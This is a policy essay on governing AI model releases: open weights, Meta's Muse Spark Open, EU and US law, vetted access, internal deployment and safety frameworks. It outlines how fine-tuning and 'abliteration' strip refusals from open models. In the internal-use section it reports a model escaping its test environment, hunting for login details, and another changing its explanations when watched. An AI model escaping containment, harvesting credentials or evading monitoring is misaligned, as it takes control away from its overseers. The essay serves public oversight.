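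The other main safeguard is training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The effects of this training are built into the weights, but a user can reverse them by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Another technique, called "abliteration," needs hardly any training. The user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern that goes with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this sort of tampering takes little skill or money, and they found thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. They want more investment in sturdier methods, such as erasing dangerous knowledge from a model. Critics say the existing versions either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

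A developer that finds a problem can publish a corrected model, but nobody has to switch to it. People who want what the correction removed have the strongest reason to keep the old version.

An open-weight model can become less dangerous after its release, even though copies of it are permanent, because software makers can fix the flaws it can exploit and most people abandon a model once better ones exist. But it can also become more dangerous as users find better ways to train it and connect it to other tools. A company that hosts its model can respond to either development. It can also publish the weights later, but it can't return to hosting alone once it has.

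### From Llama to Kimi K3

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so no law written for such models applied to either release.

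Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the following year that openness would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But Fortune (2025) notes that he also said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make publishing a model unsafe. Meta itself would decide when that point had come.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1. Within a month, Perplexity, an American search company, had retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the result. Many people would welcome that change, but it also shows that others can remove a developer's restrictions from an open-weight model, whether those restrictions serve safety or censorship.

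OpenAI took more care with gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025 after a delay for further safety tests. Its researchers retrained the model to do malicious things, which was the right sort of test because it measured how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They concluded that it would not be substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and OpenAI released it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards soon appeared. OpenAI itself had designed the test, interpreted the results and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

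By the spring of 2026, Meta seemed to have moved away from open-weight releases. In April it launched Muse Spark only as a hosted model, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called a sharp break from the Llama releases. Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which joined Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM among the leading open-weight models.

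### Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. On 15 October 2026 it published the much larger Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable American open-weight model. Meta claims it matches and sometimes beats the leading Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two linked Apple desktop computers.

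Three days earlier, Meta had announced its new top models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify the model and run it on their own. It also says the model passed release criteria drawn from Meta's safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). The extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when nobody has built guardrails around it, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. The training should stop casual misuse, but it might not stop someone who retrains the model.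 Neither article mentions a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer attacks its own safeguards.

Such a test would matter because an earlier hosted version had needed its safeguards. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the framework's "high risk" level without protections, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower." Muse Spark Open appears to be a version of 1.2, the next model in the series, whose weights Meta had promised in August. If 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, Meta would have had to remove the dangerous abilities or show that they stayed below the "high risk" level even after hostile retraining, because users can strip protections from an open-weight model.

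Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the summary published with the model, also gives little detail on this point. It rates the model's chemical, biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower, but marks the last two ratings "inferred." That suggests Meta deduced them from other evidence, perhaps from tests of the larger model from which it made Glimmer. A smaller model is usually less dangerous, so the inference is probably sound, but if it is wrong, Meta cannot withdraw the model.

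Zuckerberg had announced on 10 August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Cato Institute (2026) quotes him recommending the same arrangement to other laboratories. As described, the arrangement still leaves the decision to release each model to management, under a chief executive with majority voting control. It is also unclear from the description whether the board reviews a model before or after publication. The timing matters because a late review can still lead to the withdrawal of a hosted model, but with open weights it can only influence the next release.

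### The law on the day of release

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and preparing information for businesses that build on the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to providers of models with systemic risk, who have the full set of duties whatever the licence. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* six weeks before the release.

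Meta might not qualify for the exemption anyway. Its licence requires any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Act exempts only models whose licences let people freely use, modify and distribute them, and the Commission could well find that a licence with a revenue limit does not meet that condition.

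The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Meta's total can be roughly estimated from the model's size. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, the short piece of text that a model processes as a unit. With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would have crossed the EU's threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. In 2025, Meta reported using roughly that many tokens to train one of its Llama 4 models. Later training also counts, so Muse Spark Open was probably above the threshold.

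California's threshold is ten times higher. By the same estimate, Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach it, or a great deal of computation in later stages of training, so SB 53 may not have covered this model. If it did, Meta had to publish a report with the release and follow its own framework. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Meta had signed the White House Accord two weeks earlier, but the Accord was not law and had no deadlines yet.

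If Muse Spark Open posed systemic risk under the AI Act, Meta had to assess and reduce that risk and, because it had refused to sign the Code of Practice, find its own way to show that it complied. If the Commission later ordered a withdrawal, Meta and the European companies that host the model would have to obey, and many businesses would stop using it, but someone who had already downloaded it for a criminal purpose could keep using it.

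The Act also does little about people who strip out safeguards. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws may apply to what the person does with the modified model, but the police have to find that person to enforce them.

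On 15 October, Meta needed no outside approval to release the model. The Commission could have asked questions or tried to intervene before the upload. Afterwards, even its strongest powers could only limit how easily people obtained the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models are still closed, so open releases matter most if they soon catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones.

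An index like this averages over many skills, so the gap in the skills that matter for safety may be longer or shorter than the average. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is in practice. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories keep in-house, so the gap to the true frontier is longer.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks alone. This estimate is more useful for judging a specific danger, but it doesn't cover biology or other fields. Results on hacking tests also depend on the tools and computing time that testers give a model, and a test network may lack the people who would defend a real one. Both estimates describe models as their developers published them, and someone may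 get better results from an open model by retraining it for a particular purpose.

Even with these limits, the estimated delays are short compared with California's regulatory lag of 37 months. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. If the British estimate held for those abilities, an open-weight model would match them between early October 2026 and early January 2027. A government that restricts a hosted model may gain only about half a year before people can download something similar. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable software, but legislators would struggle to pass a statute that quickly.

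### The value of waiting

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can publish the weights now, withhold the model until it knows more, or offer it only through its own servers until then. A simple example shows how valuable a reversible decision can be.

Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 in the first period and 20 later, in arbitrary units. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case open copies would cause harm of 200. The developer will learn whether it is dangerous only after the first period.

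If the developer publishes now, it gains benefits of 30 but accepts an expected harm of 20 (10% of 200), so the release is worth 10. If it waits, it gives up the early benefit of 10 and publishes only if the model turns out to be safe, so its expected benefit is 18 (90% of the later 20). Waiting is therefore better by 8, even though the model is probably harmless.

Hosting is better still. The developer gets the early 10 and the same 90% chance of the later 20, and it can withdraw the model if the model proves dangerous, so the expected total is 28. If harm done before withdrawal lowers that total by 2 on average, the hosted release is worth 26.

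If the benefits and harm stay the same, publishing now beats waiting when the chance of danger is below about 5.6%, so a developer confident that its model is safe has little reason to hold it back. But the example assumes that the developer will learn in time whether the model is dangerous, and it may learn very little from a model that sits unused on a server. Hosting has an advantage over waiting too, because the company can watch how people use the model.

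Now suppose a rival will publish equivalent weights at the start, whatever this developer does. The expected harm of 20 will happen anyway, so it no longer counts against the developer's own release. The table shows what each choice adds.

| Choice | No rival release | Rival publishes equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 30 |
| Wait | 18 | 20 |
| Host, with the option to withdraw | 26 | 30 |

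Waiting is now the worst choice, because by the time the developer learns about the danger it is too late to prevent it. This is the strongest form of the claim that holding back is pointless if others won't hold back. One weakness is that a rival's equivalent weights would supply most of the benefits as well as the harm. If those weights supplied all of the benefits, every figure in the last column would fall to zero, and the developer would have no particular reason to publish.

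Usually a developer can only guess what its rivals will do. If it keeps the full benefits of its own release, publishing the weights is better than waiting once the chance of a rival release is above about 44%. Hosting the model is better than publishing unless the rival is certain to publish, in which case the two are equal. At a 50% chance, publishing is worth 20, waiting 19 and hosting 28, so publishing would be justified only if open weights brought more than 8 in benefits that a hosted model can't provide.

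A rival may also be several months behind, as the measured gap suggests. Withholding the weights would then delay the harm rather than prevent it, and the value of the delay would depend on what defenders could do in that time.

### What only open weights can provide

Open-weight releases have large benefits, and some of these depend on the fact that the weights cannot be withdrawn, which is also what makes releasing them risky. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because of a dispute in Washington, customers around the world lost access overnight. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers cannot lose it this way. The business can also keep its data in-house and adapt the model to its needs.

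Open weights also make the market more competitive. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now face competition from cheaper DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models that customers can run themselves. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg links this competition to safety. He argues that hoping for an all-powerful institution to act benevolently has not led to safe outcomes in the past, and proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety."

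The worry about concentrated power is serious, especially if AI becomes as capable as he expects. But a balance of power protects people only if defenders can keep up with attackers. They may be able to in hacking, since a software maker can use the same model to find and fix flaws in its products first. They are much less likely to keep up with biological weapons, because one attacker could kill a great many people before anyone developed a vaccine. Meta's own practice also falls short of the principle. It keeps its strongest models closed, and its licence for Muse Spark Open restricts larger companies that might compete with Meta by selling access to it. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit.

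Open weights also benefit researchers outside the large laboratories. Through a hosted service they can send questions and read answers, but with the weights they can study what happens inside the model and test how well its safeguards hold up. A developer could give selected researchers the same access to a closed model, but the developer would then decide who can examine it.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how openness can help with defence. The company said it used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off OpenAI's agents because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to Yeni Akit's *Meta'dan yapay zeka hamlesi! Cihaz üzerinde çalışan yeni model tanıtıldı*. Developers of closed models can respond by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That helps only organisations that have already applied, because a company under attack can't wait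 for approval.

Many American supporters of open weights worry about China. Zuckerberg says restricting open models would give Chinese developers an advantage, as Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports. If American companies publish nothing, businesses that want open weights will build on Chinese ones and may then buy Chinese cloud services. This is a good reason for an American company to match what Chinese developers already offer, but a weaker reason to go further, because Chinese companies can download American models too. Wang expects Chinese companies to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes it.

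### Marginal risk

Supporters of openness say that critics should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. OpenAI used this standard for gpt-oss. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it defended Fable 5.

The standard is sensible because withholding a model protects nobody if a would-be attacker can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. Critics who count the full danger of a new model against its developer make the mistake in the example above, where the harm was going to happen anyway.

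Each release changes the baseline for judging the next, so Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a moving target. Suppose every new open model adds 5% to the existing risk, which each developer reasonably regards as too little to matter. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, though nobody decided to accept that increase. Since no one can withdraw the earlier models, the baseline falls only if defences improve.

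The result also depends on the comparison the developer chooses. A model may be no better than its rivals at answering questions about biology but much better at carrying out a long series of steps without help. The result depends on the simulated attack too, and a test without hostile retraining will understate what a determined user could do. OpenAI did include hostile retraining in its test, but no law required it to, and there is no shared standard for how much added risk is too much.

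### Beijing and Washington

Much of the marginal-risk argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, but the Chinese government could stop them. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, but he thinks the government has not settled its policy.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said China must encourage open source and openness, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. In the same speech he called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the two parts together. Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, and they have not said which should take priority if open models become more dangerous.

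For now, Beijing has good reasons to allow publication. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut American rivals' high prices. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change this, because China already identifies and monitors its internet users closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that Beijing would act if open models became a serious hacking threat to China itself. A joint American and British analysis had rated leading Chinese models well behind in hacking ability, which may help explain why Beijing hasn't yet acted.

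A developer that publishes its models because Chinese companies will publish theirs anyway is therefore relying on a policy that could change. If Beijing did restrict its companies, an American release at the same level would add much more risk than it does now. But the models already published would remain available, and companies elsewhere might keep publishing. France's Mistral, for example, has released a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, to compete with Chinese companies.

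The White House decided not to test Chinese open models. Trump's voluntary pre-release testing programme would hardly work for them, since Moonshot has no reason to give the National Security Agency an early copy. After publication the government can test a model without anyone's cooperation, and the British and American testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July. Such a test comes too late to stop the release, but hospitals, banks and software makers can learn from it what attackers can now do. Without it, they have to find out for themselves or rely on what the developer discloses.

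### Where export controls still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still do something about open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the moment before publication, when the developer has the only copies. Even then, the law is uncertain. American export rules generally do not cover software and technology that are already public, and a company might challenge an order not to publish as a restriction on speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects source code, but whether it also protects model weights is an open question. The Commerce Department can intervene before publication only with American companies, so it could have tried to stop the release of Muse Spark Open but not that of Kimi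 K3.

Governments can also limit the use of released models by controlling the hardware needed to run them. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, so controls on advanced chips can limit how many copies a foreign company or criminal group runs at once. These controls do less to stop a single user. Muse Spark Open, for example, fits on two Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of one terabyte, and a government can't restrict ordinary office computers the way it restricts weapons.

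Most people and businesses will never run such a large model themselves but will pay a cloud company to do it. A government can order cloud companies in its territory to stop offering a dangerous model or to check who is using it. Such orders would stop many careless or opportunistic users, though probably not a foreign intelligence service.

Chip controls can also slow the training of the next Chinese model. But according to Webster, Chinese companies publish their weights partly because a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve many users while training new models. Publishing lets customers run the models on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore encourage open releases, which US officials cannot recall.

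## How release and deployment practices were set before any law covered them

Developers that keep their weights private still have to decide who may use a model, how soon and with which features. From 2019 they made these decisions themselves, and lawmakers later wrote several of their practices into rules.

### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate people by email or fill social media with abuse. It published these one at a time, in May, August and November. In a staged release like this, the developer watches how people use a weaker model before publishing a stronger one.

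OpenAI decided for itself how to release GPT-2, and began with little evidence. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gathered more over the next nine months. Its staff monitored online forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but found no sign that anyone had done it. They admitted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. The team at Cornell University found that making the model larger had a diminishing effect on how hard it was for people to tell its text from human writing.

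Other laboratories responded within months by limiting their own releases. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But GPT-2 was easy to copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced it but decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could do it.

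Companies soon moved from staged release to testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it widely, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. No legislature required staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board," or federal auditors, should help decide who gets early access, so that testers could report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would cut them off. But developers kept choosing their own testers for the next five years.

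### Release to everyone at once

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In posts, chief executive Sam Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman went ahead, partly to beat a competitor.

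Many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch of ChatGPT. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days. Although the pool was not a risk assessment, it suggests that the people closest to the product badly underestimated how far it would spread.

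Google had been more cautious about letting the public use its models. By December 2022 its leaders had reportedly declared a "code red," and they moved whole departments onto new AI products (ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*). Google told one team in an internal memo to prioritise "a response to ChatGPT," according to Fortune (2023). It also planned a "Green Lane" to speed up ethics reviews and, according to an internal presentation, would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. It introduced its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, reportedly after overruling a risk assessment that month (Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*). A Google spokesperson said at the time that the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

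Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, call this sort of choice a "costly signal," because a company is more believable when it gives something up than when it makes a promise. But the signal did not stop Anthropic's rivals from hurrying.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require a company to release a new model to a small number of users first. A company that has met these laws' requirements can offer the model to hundreds of millions of people on the first day.

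### Release to vetted users

Developers began withholding models again when some models became good at hacking. In December 2025 OpenAI started a programme that gave approved security experts a less restricted version of its coding model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense*. Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026, announcing that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations for defensive work.

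Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. In a test using weaknesses in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. These were Anthropic's own results, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that some security experts doubted the company's most alarming claims. Partners soon supplied their own evidence. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found (R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*).

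Nine days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research, to approved customers. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which relays an article from TIME, adds that OpenAI also limited access to a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that month. OpenAI's own programme was already four months old, so the two companies may have run into the same problem at about the same time, rather than OpenAI copying Anthropic.

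Leahy, who had decided for himself whether to publish his copy of GPT-2, was by then US director of the campaign group ControlAI. He told TIME that society doesn't let companies decide how much toxic pollution to put in his child's drinking water, because that is the government's job.

Within weeks the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations. It worried that the model would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have refused.

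Trump's order of 2 June then drew on the companies' practice of releasing powerful models to selected users first. It provides for voluntary government testing before release to "other trusted partners." But officials now helped select those users. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, about 20 customers had the administration's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Altman said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

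In September OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to ordinary customers but made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI based the limits on its own judgement that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking risk in its safety framework. This approach is more precise than withholding the whole model, as long as the safeguards reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

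No American statute in force by early December 2026 required developers to vet users this way. A developer could therefore end its vetting programme or admit more customers without breaking such a law. If it had promised vetting in its safety framework, it would have to revise that promise first.

### Use inside the company

The company that builds a model is often the first to use it for real work. In this internal deployment, employees may use the model to write software, analyse data or help train the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often remove safeguards internally and use "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models, powers that a public chatbot normally lacks.

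It is hard to say when each company began using its own models internally or how quickly the practice spread, because companies don't have to announce it. An experimental model can become a daily tool without a launch date. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own systems. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own statements. Amodei, for example, has said that Claude was playing a very active role in designing the next Claude.

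In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that an earlier version escaped from a restricted test environment during internal use, got onto the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. In another case, the model searched running programs for login details. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that agents under test could also seriously damage another company.

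A company relies mainly on its own tests to decide whether a model is safe enough for internal use. OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases in one test, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade oversight, and found its written reasoning harder to monitor. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra began to recognise when someone was watching it and changed its explanations. A low misbehaviour rate is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested.

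### Which rules reach internal use

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally." Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively." The word could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work.

The states also let each company decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more of the company's systems. Each change may look minor, but by March the model can do far more than it could in January. The next regular report to the state will contain only a summary, so officials may not be able to tell how much the model has changed.

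Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act usually covers a model even if it never goes on sale. The Act treats a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use, and Recital 97 adds that a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. A company that connects a model to its internal tools has arguably put such a system into service. However, the same recital excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exclusion for models it uses as research assistants, but the Commission could reply that designing the next model is essential to the product the company will sell.

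Even if the Commission won that argument, it might learn little. Under the Code of Practice, companies send detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. For a model they keep internal, regulators mainly receive the general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. New York's registration requirement has a similar weakness. Officials learn which companies build frontier models but not what those companies run internally, so they can't ask more specific questions until someone tells them what to ask about.

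Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit trial plans before testing begins. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky use behind closed doors as well as public release.

There is good reason to be cautious about regulating internal use, because it is also how companies find problems before the public encounters them. Anthropic said that the final Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than earlier models. A rule that treated every experiment as a deployment would slow this work and give officials too many reports to review. It would make more sense to base supervision on what a model can access. An experiment on an isolated computer needs less supervision than an agent with internet access and permission to change the company's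 software. The European Code already moves in this direction by listing access to additional tools among the changes that can require a company to update its report on a model.

### System cards and outside testing

Some of developers' voluntary practices were worth copying into law. In 2019, OpenAI published a short "model card" for GPT-2 that described the model and its limits. Developers later expanded these into system cards, which report test results, known dangers and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was 244 pages long, even though the company was withholding the model from the public. California's SB 53 may have required some report by then, since it covers models that a developer makes available to outside partners, but it did not require that much detail.

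Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies already knew how to write these documents, so European and American lawmakers could require them without inventing a procedure. Companies also could not plausibly claim that writing them was impossible.

Outside testing also started as a private arrangement. Under its standard agreement, OpenAI required GPT-2 researchers to send it their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. The researchers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. That limit gave them some protection, but OpenAI still chose the researchers and decided what counted as a safety reason.

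Lawmakers can keep a useful practice and correct its weaknesses, as Illinois did by requiring independent audits. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, warns in Tom's Hardware that companies could otherwise form a "safety cartel" by writing rules that also suit their commercial interests. His concern is reasonable, although a rule that benefits a large company may still make its models safer.

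The US government has been slower to start publishing test results. A CSET notice, *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), says that TechCrunch examined in July how little the public knew about the government's decision to clear GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. When the government approves a model without publishing its reasons, outsiders may still have to trust the tester, which is the worst feature of private testing.

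### What an order can still change

An order can quickly change who has access to a hosted model, as the June order against Anthropic did. It can also change which features people can use and whether new customers need approval.

The effects of wide use are much harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Many could switch to another chatbot within minutes, but switching is harder for a business that has connected an AI agent to its files, payments and customer records. Von Thun recommends rules that make competing systems work together, so that such businesses can leave. These rules would also make a safety order less disruptive, provided the alternatives were safe.

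Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which they expect future customers to pay for. By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for stock market listings at valuations approaching $1 trillion (The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*). A government can still order the companies to slow releases, but investors will expect them to resist.

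Other effects can't be reversed. A model's weights may leak even if the developer meant to offer the model only through a hosted service. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion that way in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). An order also can't undo a break-in by an AI agent. If a company used an inadequately tested model to design its successor, an official could order the company to delete both models, but its engineers would still know the research methods that the first model helped them discover.

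### Is this path dependence?

Path dependence means that an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt, so people keep to it even if they would choose differently starting over. A company that trains its staff, builds its products and signs its contracts around fast releases will find it harder to switch to slow ones later. Showing path dependence requires evidence that the earlier choice keeps people from changing course, not just that it came first.

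OpenAI set an early example of staged release with GPT-2, but most companies abandoned the practice and returned to something similar only when models became more dangerous. The example may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to announce Mythos without releasing it. Jack Clark, who managed the public side of the GPT-2 release as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic, and he and his colleagues already knew that a laboratory could do this. But the danger of Mythos might have led Anthropic to the same decision without that experience.

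The release of ChatGPT is stronger evidence that one release can change a rival's behaviour, because Google cited it in its own memo as the reason for new work. This is evidence of competition but not necessarily of lock-in, since Google might have released a chatbot soon anyway. Showing lock-in would require evidence that companies later wanted to return to slower releases but found they would lose too much by doing so. The restrictions on Mythos and Astra show that developers could still hold back an exceptional model or feature, but not that a company could sustain this across all its products.

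In April 2026, Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that Mythos had caused a policy reset in Washington but that its direction was undecided. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, told R&D World in June that decisions made in this "very malleable window" would have huge effects later. He may be right, but it will take years to find out.

The wording of the law gives stronger evidence of path dependence. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, and it requires public reports at that point. For internal use, it requires only confidential summaries. Kwon and Casper trace this approach to older product law, in which a company develops a product, sells it and only then exposes others to its risks. New York adopted nearly the same provisions, including the undefined phrase about "extensive" internal use. Companies have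 since built their compliance work around these terms, so legislators in other states who consider a different definition will be told that it adds cost. Legislators can still change the wording, but they now have to justify the expense as well as the change itself.

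## Company safety policies and the pauses of 2026

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. No law required one at the time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide several times whether to stop training or testing their models. No regulator made these decisions for them, so the decisions show how internal governance works when a developer has to restrain itself.

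### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical." According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

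The company then tests the model. OpenAI gave Astra 20 serious software flaws that had only recently become public, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training. While working on them, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, which meant it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI had followed a similar procedure for biology in June 2025, when it added safeguards as its models approached the lower "High" threshold.

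Test results are often harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish, so a company's measurements can lag behind its technology, as the law does.

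Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who administers the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The company needs their approval of the risk assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the model's marginal risk.

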